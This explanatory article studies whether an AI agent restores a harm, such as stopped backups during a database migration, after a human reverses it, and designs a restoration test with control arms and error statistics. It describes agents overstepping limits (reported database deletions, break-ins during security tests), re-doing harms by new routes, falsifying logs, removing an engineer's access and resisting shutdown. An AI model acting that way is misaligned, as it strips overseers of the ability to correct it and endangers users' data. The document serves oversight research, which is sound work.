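# Whether an AI agent restores a harmful outcome after humans reverse it

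## What does it mean for an agent to restore a harm?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes many actions, in software or in the physical world, to complete a task. Agents write and run programs, use websites and administer servers, often with only occasional human supervision. Some of the changes they make are harmful, and a person may undo a harm while the agent is still working. The agent may then leave the repair alone, or it may restore the harm by bringing it back. Its response is evidence about whether the original harm was a side effect of its method, a means to another goal, or the goal itself.

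Definitions of "agent" vary but overlap on the points that matter here. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes a system that performs complex tasks adaptively, uses tools and acts on its environment with little or no human oversight. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, includes only systems that can change things on a computer, choose their own tools and handle incomplete instructions. An agent with write access to a server can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot often does harm through a user who acts on its output.

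Instructions are normally incomplete because nobody who hands over a task lists everything that should stay as it is. OpenAI expects its models to fill in missing details themselves during such work while carefully controlling real-world side effects, according to its explanation of the document that sets out how they should behave. A side effect is a change the agent causes that was not part of its task. In the standard example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. The same paper gives a reason to expect side effects to be bad on average, since they disturb conditions that people may have arranged to suit themselves.

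### A migration and its backups

Suppose a company asks an agent to migrate its customer database from an old server to a new one. The agent copies the tables in daily batches and checks each batch, which takes about a week. The old server backs up its data at two o'clock every night. On the first day, the agent stops these backups, which it was not asked to do. The next morning, an engineer notices the missing backup and restarts the schedule. She sends the agent no message and leaves it running with tables still to move.

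In a reversal, a person undoes an agent's change while the agent's task is still running, as the engineer did by restarting the backups. The agent restores the harm if it then stops the backups again, whether by the same method or a different one. Here, "restore" always refers to bringing back the harm, not to recovering data from a backup.

The question of restoration arises only when someone can undo the harm in time. Much of the earlier writing on side effects focused on harms that can't easily be undone. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), for example, singles out effects that are "irreversible or difficult to reverse". One such loss occurred in April 2026, when a coding agent working for PocketOS, a company that makes rental management software, deleted a storage volume that held both the live database and its backups, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's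 database (and its backups)*. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to intervene partway, and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the resulting outage at 30 hours. A stopped backup schedule is easier to reverse because one command restarts it, although no command can recover the copy that the server failed to make on the first night.

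### By-product, means or end

The first day's record shows only that the agent stopped the backups. It does not show why, and at least three histories fit it.

In one case, the agent ran a maintenance script that suspends every scheduled job on the server, including the backup job, so that nothing would write to the tables while it copied them. The stopped backups were a by-product of the plan, which would have worked just as well if the backups had kept running.

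In another case, the old server was short of disk space. Each night's backup took up space that the agent needed for temporary copies, so the agent stopped the backups. Stopping them was a means here, because the agent's plan depended on the space this left free.

Training may also have left the agent with a preference for servers that run nothing on a schedule. Such an agent would stop the backups even if the disk were half empty and the migration were finished, because having them stopped is an end in itself for it. This preference would be strange, and for backups it is surely the least likely explanation. But Bengio and colleagues describe how a model can draw a wrong general lesson from its training data and so acquire a goal that its developers never intended.

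Moral philosophers have long drawn the same distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* contrasts two bomber pilots whose raids will kill equal numbers of civilians. The terror bomber needs the deaths to break the enemy's will. The tactical bomber aims at a military target and foresees the deaths but doesn't need them. Philosophers use the contrast to ask what a person may permissibly do. An engineer running an agent has a more practical interest in it, because whether the agent needs a harm bears on what the agent will do next.

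*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a more exact version. In its simplest form, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, given a guarantee that the other action would cause that outcome too. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the fire. If Bob were guaranteed the money either way, he would have a reason to leave the garage standing, so he intended to collect the money. If he were guaranteed only that the car would be destroyed either way, he would still have no reason to leave the garage standing, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

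The same test applies to the backups. The agent with the maintenance script could instead copy the tables without running the script. Even if the backups were guaranteed to stay off either way, this would still be worse, because the remaining scheduled jobs would still write to the tables. So the agent did not intend to stop the backups. The agent that is short of disk space could instead leave the schedule alone. If the backups were again guaranteed to stay off, the space would remain free and the agent would lose nothing, so it did intend to stop them. The same is true of the agent that likes idle servers. Ward and colleagues' definition therefore excludes by-products but counts both means and ends as intended. They want this result, and their coffee-fetching robot intends every step that gets it to the coffee. To tell a means from an end, we also have to ask whether the agent would still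 want the backups off if it had all the disk space it could use.

"Want" and "intend" are shorthand here. Staufer and colleagues warn that such words can suggest a human-like mind where there is only computation. In Ward and colleagues' approach, the words describe how an agent's choice would change if the facts changed, so using them doesn't require a view about minds.

Real cases are less tidy than the three histories, in ways that matter later:

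- An agent may know perfectly well that a by-product will occur. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) notes that the law treats a side effect as intended, "obliquely", if it was extremely likely to follow. An agent that read the list of jobs before running the script might be guilty in that sense. It would still have no use for the stopped backups.
- An agent may have several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. Stopping the backups might free disk space and also lighten the load on the server, where neither gain by itself would have been worth the trouble. Ward and colleagues extend their definition so that both gains count as intended.
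- The boundary between a means and a by-product can depend on how one describes the harm, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses as the "problem of closeness". The agent that is short of space needs there to be no new backup files. It does not need the company to be unable to recover its data. Yet these are nearly the same fact. The practical way out is to assign the role to whatever the engineer reversed, here the halted schedule, because that is the state the agent can either leave alone or bring back.

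The harm itself doesn't show which of the three histories led to it, and its severity is a poor guide. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) points out that harmful side effects can occur even when an agent's objective matches what its user wants, because the agent didn't know enough about its surroundings. People are also more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it, a tendency that philosophers name after Joshua Knobe. The engineer's reversal provides new evidence because observers can see how the agent responds to it.

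### Four responses to the repair

The agent may notice that the backups are running again and work around them by using smaller batches, pausing at two o'clock or requesting a larger disk. It might also ask the engineer whether it may suspend the backups for one night, in which case the harm stays reversed unless she agrees.

The agent may carry on without noticing that anything has changed. An agent learns about its surroundings only through inputs such as the output of its commands, the files it opens and the messages people send. The engineer sent no message, so unless something prompts the agent to look at the schedule again, its working notes will still list the backups as off. Agents also lose track of their progress, which Bengio and colleagues listed in February 2026 among the common failures on longer tasks.

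In that case, whether the backups keep running depends on the agent's remaining steps. If the agent only has to copy tables and compare them, the backups run every night until the migration is over. But if its routine for each batch begins with the maintenance script, the next batch suspends every scheduled job again, including the backups. The engineer finds a second stoppage a day after she fixed the first, and it may well look to her like defiance, although the agent has taken no account of her. This still counts as restoration, because the definition requires only that the agent brought the outcome back, whether or not it was trying to. For the agent that was short of space, the new backups could also fill the disk and cause a copy to fail, and the agent could follow the error message to the schedule. It would then know about the repair and have to choose how to respond.

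The agent may also stop the backups again, knowing that someone has restarted them. It could do so a different way, such as by pointing the backup job at a folder that does not exist or changing the password the job uses. The schedule would then look normal, but no backups would be made.

The agent may instead act against the engineer's ability to restart the backups. It could remove her permission to edit the schedule, delete the backup program, or switch off the alert that told her a backup was missing. These actions target the person who corrects the agent rather than the backups, and the agent could take any of them before it interferes with the backups again. This behaviour bears on corrigibility, the property of accepting correction, modification and shutdown without working against them.

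### Repairing the harm and changing the agent

If the backups stay on after the restart, the company has lost only one night's copy and a few minutes of an engineer's time. It can treat harms of this kind as ordinary mistakes, by watching for them and fixing them, and the agent can finish its work.

Now suppose the agent has five batches left, runs one a day, and stops the backups each time. The engineer restarts the schedule every morning, but it is off again by two o'clock the following night. Counting the first night, the company goes six nights without a backup. Only her last repair holds, because the migration is finished by then. Checking more often would help only if she could catch each stoppage before the next backup was due, and agents work faster than people do. Bengio and colleagues give this speed as a general reason why failures by agents can do more damage, since it leaves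 humans fewer chances to intervene.

If a harm returns, someone therefore needs to stop or change the agent. Bengio and colleagues define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. Restarting the backups changes the server but neither adjusts nor halts the agent.

How large the change must be depends on the role the harm plays. For the maintenance script, one line that exempts the backup job will probably do. The agent that needs disk space may need only a bigger disk or a plain instruction to leave the backups alone. These fixes would not change the motive of an agent that wants the backups off for their own sake, and if the company blocks one route, such an agent has reason to look for another. The company would have to take away its access, retrain it or shut it down. Even shutting it down might not work if the agent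 shows shutdown resistance, meaning that it acts to prevent or delay its own termination.

A company will scrap useful agents over a badly written script if it treats every repeated stoppage as a sign of a hostile goal, and it will keep repairing the damage if it treats every stoppage as a slip. Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, places current cases in a grey area between unintentional harmful actions and persistent harmful goals, and warns against treating forms of misalignment that differ in urgency as the same.

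An agent can cause severe damage without seeking power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) observes that worries about catastrophe from AI have centred on power-seeking, meaning the pursuit of resources and influence that would help with almost any goal. An agent that stops backups to finish a migration isn't seeking power, but the company may lose its customer records if the old server fails that week. According to Fortune (2025), an agent made by the software firm Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes in July 2025, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets out conditions under which pursuing a fixed objective provably ends in catastrophe, and traces the danger to extraordinary competence.

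Anthropic reached a related conclusion in September 2026 about four incidents in which its models broke into real third-party systems during security tests. It blamed biased reasoning and "recklessness", a readiness to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task, and found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own models, but METR, an independent evaluation group, has agreed to investigate the same incidents.

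## Why would restoring an outcome show that the agent was pursuing it?

After the engineer restarts the backups, the agent has a reason to stop them again if it was pursuing the stoppage, but not otherwise. Scientists were reasoning about animals and machines in this way by the 1940s.

### Purpose as the correction of error

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to define purpose by considering only what an object does to its surroundings and how outside events change what it does, without looking inside it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

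"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls behaviour purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. A clock runs in an orderly way but has no final condition to work towards. A person can use a gun for a purpose, but reaching a goal is not part of how the gun itself works. The paper acknowledges that this definition is vague, and its narrower notion of negative feedback is more useful here. In negative feedback, the gap between the object's present state and the goal controls what the object does, as in a torpedo that homes in on its target.

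The maintenance script from the migration and an agent that checks the schedule each evening would both undo the engineer's repair. The script resembles the clock because it suspends the scheduled jobs whenever it runs, whether or not the backups are on. The agent resembles the torpedo if it acts only when it finds the backups running.

A test based on reversal would miss some purposeful behaviour. Rosenblueth and colleagues mention a snake that strikes at a frog too fast for its senses to guide the movement once it has begun. Likewise, an agent might stop the backups on purpose but never look at the schedule again, so it would not undo the repair. Their paper also describes a cat that runs towards the place where a mouse is going to be. Similarly, an agent that predicted the engineer would restart the backups could remove the engineer's permissions first, and there would be no reversal to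 observe.

### Powers's test, applied to the backups

William Powers built a theory of psychology on negative feedback. As Richard Marken explains in his foreword to Powers's *Living Control Systems* (1989), the theory starts from the fact that animals build webs and dams over and over in surroundings that keep interfering. They can do so only by varying their actions to cancel the interference. Powers called this control. An animal's actions have many results, but it controls only some of them, and Powers devised the "test for the controlled variable" to find out which.

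The core of the test, according to the British magazine The Psychologist, is to disturb what the organism perceives in various ways and observe which actions follow. Powers (1979) tried his methods in a simple experiment with a human subject in *The Nature of Robots*, a series for the computing magazine BYTE. The test does not require the system to be alive, so an observer could apply it to the migration agent as follows.

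1. Guess the variable. The observer picks something that the agent may be keeping steady. "The backup schedule is off" is one guess. "The old server has enough free disk space" and "nothing writes to the tables during a copy" are others, and the first day's record fits them all.
2. Disturb it. The engineer's restart does this for the first guess. A single disturbance might coincide with some unrelated event, so the observer would also try others, such as moving the backup to four o'clock or starting one by hand.
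3. Predict what happens if nothing opposes the disturbance. With five nights of migration left, the restarted schedule should produce five backups. The prediction has to allow for the state of the server, since a nearly full disk could make a backup fail without any action by the agent.
4. Compare the prediction with the result. If five backups appear, nothing opposed the restart and the first guess fails. If none appear, something probably did.
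5. Check that the opposition comes from the agent. A colleague may have changed the schedule, or a configuration tool may reset the server every evening. The server's logs should show which account made the change.
6. Check that the opposition depends on the agent's perceiving the variable. The observer could make the status command report that the backups are off while they are in fact running. If something the agent does still stops them, it is not responding to the reported status, and a routine step such as the script is the likely explanation.

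The last step follows from Powers's central claim that a system controls what it perceives. An agent that relies on the status command has nothing to correct as long as the command shows that the backups are off.

The initial guess about what the agent controls matters as much as the checks that follow. The agent that is short of disk space stops the backups again after the first restart, so the guess that it controls the schedule seems to pass. The engineer then restarts them a second time and adds a large disk, and the agent leaves them running. If she instead left the backups off and filled the disk with other files, the agent would delete some of them or ask for more room. It controls free space, and stopping the backups was one way of maintaining it. Powers expected such layers because, in his model, living things keep some variables steady in order to control others.

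Varied actions are also better evidence of control than repeated ones. An agent that issues the same command every day may only be repeating a step. If the engineer disables that command and the agent then points the backup job at a folder that does not exist, it has obtained the same result through a different action.

### Returning to a target

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere within a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps moving towards the same targets when something disturbs it. The definition applies to the whole system, of which an agent may be one part.

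One of his examples is close to the engineer's situation. If somebody removes a few walls during the night from a house that a crew is building, the crew puts up new ones the next day. A short program that computes the square root of two by improving an estimate step by step also recovers from interference. If someone overwrites the estimate halfway through, the program corrects it and still reaches the same answer. But if something nudges a satellite into a different orbit, the satellite stays in the new orbit.

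If a harm is only a by-product and no routine repeats it, the engineer can change the schedule and it will stay changed, like the satellite's orbit. Flint also discusses a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but does not make the bottle an optimising system, because a molecule that gets outside has no tendency to go back in. Similarly, the first night's stoppage is weak evidence that the agent was pursuing that outcome, because backups that stay off don't show that the agent would stop them again if someone restarted them.

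Several different states can count as the agent's target, so the agent can restore an outcome without recreating exactly what the engineer undid. Suppose the agent suspended a backup job and an engineer turned it back on. If the agent then sets the job to write to a missing folder, the company still gets no new backups. An observer who checked only whether the schedule was on would wrongly conclude that the agent had left the repair alone.

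Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree. A ball in a valley rolls back to the bottom after someone moves it, but a barrier will stop it. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom will also get it past the barrier. In the migration, the script can restore the harm only while the suspend command works. An agent pursuing the stoppage may also find a way around a lock on the schedule. The more kinds of obstacle the harm survives, the less likely a fixed routine is to explain its return.

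Flint's definition applies to the agent and the server together, so an observer who sees the harm return still needs Powers's fifth step to identify which of them brought it back. Flint also sets aside whether optimisation requires intention, and a growing tree meets his definition.

### Adapting when the facts change

Causal definitions of agency come closer to capturing intention. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, the rule by which they choose actions, if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. The paper proposes testing for this adaptation to tell whether a system is trying to influence something or merely happens to influence it.

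Its simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but it slips on ice and ends up going the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. By going right, the mouse finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, compared with 0.30 for going left. The mouse would go left if it learned that the cheese was usually on the left, or if the ice became so slippery that it usually ended up on the wrong side.

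The mouse therefore adapts both to where the cheese is and to how its choices affect its position. To find out whether it values the cheese or its position for its own sake, Kenton and colleagues imagine that its chance of finding cheese no longer depends on where it stands. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, which shows that it valued its position only as a means of getting cheese.

The same test works for the backups. Suppose the engineer sends them to a separate disk, so that they no longer take up space on the old server, and then changes the command that suspends them. An agent that needed only the space has no reason to look for the new command. If the agent finds it and uses it, the agent wants the backups off either as an end in itself or for some benefit that the engineer has not thought to remove. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that if a model leaves out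 what an agent really values, whatever leads directly to it will look like the goal.

The agent also has to know about the changes. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes made before a system settles on its policy, which it can adapt to, from later changes that it does not know about. If an agent has not looked at the schedule since the first day, the engineer's unannounced restart is the second kind, and we cannot infer anything about the agent's goals from its failure to respond.

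Ward and colleagues' definition of intention, from section 1, depends on what the agent would prefer if an outcome were guaranteed, so using it requires knowing what the agent values. They therefore add a version that relies on behaviour alone. Roughly, the agent intended the outcome if it would adopt a different policy in the same environment with the outcome guaranteed. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always makes the best available choice and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. Real agents meet these conditions approximately at best.

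They apply the behavioural version to programs trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One program had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When experimenters placed the coin directly in front of it, the program still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there. Another program, trained with coins in many places, took the coin and no longer ran to the end.

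Ward and colleagues guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent stops working for it, whereas the engineer reverses the outcome and can see whether the agent starts working for it again. These two tests can lead to different conclusions. The agent with the maintenance script would undo her repair the next day, which looks like pursuit, but, as section 1 explained, it would still run the script even if the backups were guaranteed to stay off. The case for pursuit is therefore much stronger if the agent acts when the outcome is missing and stops acting when the outcome is guaranteed.

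The philosopher Michael Bratman argues similarly that people who intend a result keep track of whether it is happening and try again if it is not. If a raid killed nobody, a terror bomber would have a reason to fly another, but a tactical bomber who had destroyed his military target would not.

The behavioural version can also misjudge intent, as it does in one of Ward and colleagues' own examples. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user. A likelier explanation is that the added sentence made the model treat the request as dangerous. A reversal can likewise give an agent new information. An agent that stopped the backups on purpose may find them running again, infer that somebody wants them on, and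 leave them alone.

### What a restored harm leaves open

A thermostat restores the temperature of a room after somebody opens a window. IAPCT (2022), the association for Powers's theory, uses it as an example of control because it holds the room at its setting despite changes in the weather and in the number of people inside. It does this without any awareness of the person at the window or malice towards them. An agent that keeps stopping the backups may also be controlling them without registering that it is overriding anyone. Evidence of awareness has to come from something other than the repeated stopping, perhaps from the agent's notes about the engineer.

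Whether a thermostat qualifies depends on the definition. It corrects errors, as Rosenblueth and colleagues require, and it would pass Powers's test. But Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent, because it would not adapt if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known of the change, so the thermostat and its design process together do count. For the same reason, when a program's policy no longer changes after training, Kenton and colleagues generally count the program and its training process together as the agent, not the program alone. Language models are harder to classify because, as Ward and colleagues argue, GPT-4 adapts to new information in its prompt. If an agent restores a harm out of trained habit, the explanation may lie in its training rather than in anything it worked out during the migration.

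Restoration also doesn't show whether the agent pursued the outcome as a means or as an end. The agent that is short of disk space and the agent that prefers idle servers may behave identically until the last table is copied. After that, the first agent no longer has a reason to stop the backups.

Restoring a harmful outcome is weaker evidence that an agent was pursuing it if agents that weren't pursuing it often restore it too. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 1,000 agents that stop backups are pursuing the stoppage, whether as a means or an end. Suppose also that 90% of these stop the backups again after humans restart them, and that 30% of the other 900 do so through a routine step or some other innocent cause. Then 360 agents restore the harm, but only 90 of them, or a quarter, were pursuing it. Switching to a new method when the first is blocked would be stronger evidence.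 If 40% of the agents pursuing the stoppage do this and 1% of the others do, then 49 agents switch methods, and 40 of them, about 82%, were pursuing the stoppage.

On the same assumptions, 640 agents leave the repair alone and only 10 of them were pursuing the harm, so an agent that does not restore the harm looks almost certainly innocent. But this depends on the pursuers noticing the repair. If only half of them notice, 55 pursuers leave it alone, along with the 630 other agents. The chance that such an agent was pursuing the harm is then 8%, only slightly below the observer's initial 10%.

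## How is a restoration test built and scored?

If one agent stops the backups twice, the engineer cannot tell why. A routine, a shortage of disk space and a preference for idle servers can all produce the same two stoppages. In a restoration test, experimenters reverse a harm in mid-task many times, under different conditions, and record how often the agent restores it. No published experiment appears to have run the whole test on a harmful side effect, but researchers have tried most of its parts separately. The steps are:

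1. Choose a harm that someone can undo completely, and define it in advance as a state that a program can check.
2. Give the agent its task and wait until it causes the harm without any prompting.
3. Save the state of the agent and the state of the server together.
4. Start matched continuations from the saved state, meaning runs that differ only in the change under test.
5. Reverse the harm in some of them.
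6. Record what the agent does until the task ends or its budget runs out.

### Choosing a harm that someone can undo

If part of the harm survives the reversal, an observer can't tell whether the agent brought it back or the engineer never removed it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration of an earlier state. A full record of that state must exist. The person responsible must be able to write it back without anyone else's help. And nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. They sort agents' actions into five classes, applied here to the migration:

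| Class | What recovery takes | Example from the migration |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | The agent lists the scheduled jobs |
| Restorable | Writing back the recorded earlier state | The agent suspends the backup schedule at noon |
| Compensable | A further action that reaches an acceptable substitute at a limited, known cost | The agent cancels a rented disk, and the company pays a fee to rent another |
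| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | The agent removes the engineer's access to the server |
| Irreversible | No recovery is possible | The agent sends customer records to an outsider |

An engineer can fully reverse the suspension of a backup schedule for only a few hours. If the agent suspends the schedule at noon and the engineer restarts it at one, the company has lost nothing. Experimenters should have the schedule restarted before the first backup is due, because nobody can recover a missed copy afterwards.

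*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses a similar scheme but treats a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi treat deliberate delivery to outsiders as irreversible, even if someone can delete the stored message. The stricter rule suits a restoration test better. Someone who has read the customer records still knows what they contain after the correction arrives, so the harm remains and the agent has nothing to restore.

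An undo command may also restore less than its users expect. Waghmare and Sufi tried the documented way of undoing a commit in Git, a system that tracks versions of code. During a merge, the command brought back the files but lost the record that the merge was in progress. In another experiment, they restored a file from a saved copy after a second person had edited it, which erased those edits in all eight trials.

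That second failure could create a false restoration. If the engineer reversed the stoppage by returning the whole server to that morning's snapshot, she would also erase the tables that the agent had copied since. The agent would have to copy them again and might rerun the maintenance script, in which case her rollback would have caused the stoppage to return. To avoid this, she should change only the schedule.

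Suitable harms may be scarce. Of the 536 tools in Waghmare and Sufi's draft registry, 203 have some effect, and only 31 of these are labeled restorable. Sufi then rated a sample that included all 31 and judged only two tools restorable. Most of those ratings began as proposals from an AI system, so the count is rough, but such a low count is a good reason to rehearse the reversal before the test.

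The definition of the harm should include other ways the agent could cause the same result. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) labels each state of a computer as harmful or safe using a definition fixed beforehand. For the migration, the harm could be defined as the server failing to make a complete backup at two o'clock, however the agent causes that failure.

### Saving one state and restarting it

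Agents may rarely cause the harm unprompted. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models realistic computing tasks with a tempting shortcut that most versions of the tasks forbade. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. If agents stopped the backups at the same rate, experimenters would need about 2,000 runs to collect 100 cases.

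A smaller disk might raise the rate. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues saw their largest increase, 15.7 percentage points, when they blocked the official way to finish the task. But if an agent has no harmless way to finish, its actions show little about what it would choose if it had one. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) therefore includes a harmless action in every scenario. In the migration, the agent should always be able to copy the tables in smaller batches.

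The saved state has to include what the agent has read and done as well as what is on the server. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pairs the agent's context (the text the model works from) with the files in its workspace. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also saved the available tools and the agent's step counters before starting its matched continuations. AgentRewind cannot undo effects outside the workspace, such as network requests. Each continuation therefore needs its own sealed copy of the server, so that an email from one run cannot affect another.

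Continuations from the same state will still differ, because a language model chooses its output partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the output is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it just to get steadier results, since this can change the behaviour under study. Experimenters can instead measure the randomness by running the agent twice from the same state with nothing changed. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) did this and found that some outcomes differed between the two runs. A difference between conditions matters only if it is larger than the difference between such unchanged runs.

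### Six conditions to compare

Experimenters call the conditions of a comparison its arms. A restoration test needs six:

- No reversal. The backups stay off, and the experimenters count any further stop commands.
- Silent reversal. The engineer restarts the schedule and sends no message.
- Reversal with an explanation. She also tells the agent that she restarted the backups because the company needs a copy every night.
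- Harm never happened. The schedule is on, just as it is after a reversal, but the agent's context contains no stoppage.
- Reversal with the need removed. She restarts the schedule and adds enough disk space for both the backups and the agent's temporary copies.
- Reversal after the causing step. She waits until the agent has finished the part of the task that produced the stoppage. The migration would need a final stage for this, such as a comparison of all the tables, in which the agent no longer runs the script but still needs temporary space.

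The no-reversal arm tests whether the agent stops acting once it has the outcome, which is the other half of the evidence required in section 2. It is close to Ward and colleagues' test, in which the outcome is guaranteed. The need-removed arm applies the same idea to the free space that the stoppage was meant to create.

The never-happened arm is the hardest to build. The better method is to replace the harmful step with a harmless version, both in the agent's context and on the server. For example, the script could run but leave the backup job in place, or the agent could check the disk and go on copying. Experimenters could instead rerun the first day until an agent got through it without stopping the backups, but those runs would favour agents less inclined to stop them, and the comparison would exaggerate the effect of the reversal.

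### What each role predicts

Experimenters should write down their predictions before seeing any results. The predictions below assume the agent can find out about the reversal and has time to respond. "Returns" means the harm comes back often, but not necessarily in every run.

| Role of the stoppage | No reversal: more stop commands? | Silent reversal | Need removed | Causing step over | Harm never happened |
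|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By-product of the script | Yes | Returns | Returns | Stays away | Arises |
| Means of saving disk space | No | Returns | Stays away | Returns | Arises |
| End in itself | No | Returns | Returns | Returns | Arises |

Silently reversing an outcome is not enough to show whether it was a by-product, a means or an end for the agent. A by-product does not come back once the step that caused it is over, because nothing else produces it. A means does not come back once the agent no longer needs it, while an end comes back in both cases.

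An agent can seem to want the stoppage for its own sake when the stoppage helps it in a way the testers overlooked. A restoration test therefore also needs a version in which the stoppage doesn't benefit the agent at all. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues included a comparable version of each task, in which they permitted the shortcut but made it useless.

The table omits the explanation arm because its result depends on more than the role of the harm. An agent that needs the space may still leave the backups on once it knows the engineer wants them. The difference between the silent and explanation arms therefore measures how the agent responds to a person's reasons.

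### The score and two worked cases

The score is the restoration rate after a silent reversal minus the rate at which the harm arises in the never-happened arm. It measures how much more often the harm appears when the agent has already caused it and humans have reversed it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues scored their runs from the state of the environment, not from the model's written reasoning, and used the transcripts as a check. The same approach works here, since a program can look for a complete backup after two o'clock each night.

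A restoration test should count failed attempts separately. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, models sometimes attempted the harmful action early in a run but later refused.

Both of the following cases are invented, with 100 runs in each arm. In the first, the agent restores the stoppage in 40 runs after a silent reversal, and the stoppage arises in 35 runs where it had never happened. The score is 5 percentage points. Miller gives the standard error of such a difference, which is a measure of how much it would vary by chance if someone repeated the experiment:

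√(0.40 × 0.60 / 100 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 100) ≈ 0.068, or about 7 points.

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −8 to 18 points, so the results are compatible with no difference.

In the second case, the agent again restores the stoppage in 40 runs, but it arises in only 5 runs of the never-happened arm. The score is 35 points, with a standard error of about 5:

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 100 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 100) ≈ 0.054.

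The interval runs from about 24 to 46 points. A routine the agent would have run anyway can explain only about 5 of the 40 restorations. The other 35 or so depend on the agent having caused the stoppage before, perhaps because it had built its plan around the free space. The score doesn't show whether the stoppage was a means or an end. It also doesn't rule out an innocent effect of the agent's earlier work, such as an out-of-date list of settings in its notes.

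The first case is even more ambiguous. If the agent uses the maintenance script in about four runs out of ten, the backups will stop equally often whether or not the engineer has just reversed a stoppage. But an agent that stops the backups on purpose to free disk space can also show equal rates, because it may find the same solution afresh in the never-happened arm. Even an agent that wants the backups off as an end in itself could produce this result.

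The other arms can show why the agent restored the outcome. If restorations fell from 40 runs to 5 when the engineer added a disk, most were a means of saving space. If they stayed near 40 with the new disk but fell to 5 once the script had finished, most were by-products. A fall to 20 in each of these arms would suggest a mixture, but the counts alone would not show which explanation applied to a particular run.

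A small difference also doesn't prove that two rates are equal. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which researchers decide in advance the largest difference they will treat as none. Suppose the limit is 10 points either way. The interval in the first case extends to 18, so the experimenters could not claim equality. They would need about 720 runs per arm for the interval around a 5-point difference to fit within the limit.

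These formulas are least reliable when there are few runs or rates are close to zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 data points. If an agent restored the harm in none of 100 runs, the usual standard error would be zero, as if the true rate were known exactly. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which in this case would run from 0 to 3.7%.

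Matched continuations can reduce the uncertainty. Some saved states make a stoppage likely in every arm, and experimenters can remove this shared variation by subtracting one arm's result from the other's for each state. If the correlation between the arms is 0.5, the standard error in the first case falls from 6.8 points to 4.8 under Miller's formula, which still leaves it almost as large as the difference itself.

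Ten continuations from each of ten saved states give less information than 100 independent runs. If outcomes from the same state have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of a 40% rate rises from 4.9 percentage points to 11.5. In Miller's example with quiz questions, asking each question four times halves the variance, but no amount of repetition reduces it by more than two-thirds. After a few continuations per state, experimenters gain more precision by collecting new states than by running more continuations.

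### Reversing the harm again

A second reversal shows what the agent does once its first restoration has failed to last. The experimenters reverse the harm each time it returns, up to a fixed limit, much as Tan, Meng and colleagues repeated their edits to an agent's code in *SWE-Touch* (2026). After each reversal, they record which of these responses follows:

1. The agent stops restoring the harm, and finishes the task another way or gives it up.
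2. It asks the engineer before it touches the backups again.
3. It repeats the action it used before.
4. It changes route, for instance by pointing the backup job at a missing folder.
5. It hides the act by altering a log or reporting that the backups are running when it has information that they are not.
6. It blocks the next reversal by removing the engineer's access or deleting the backup program.

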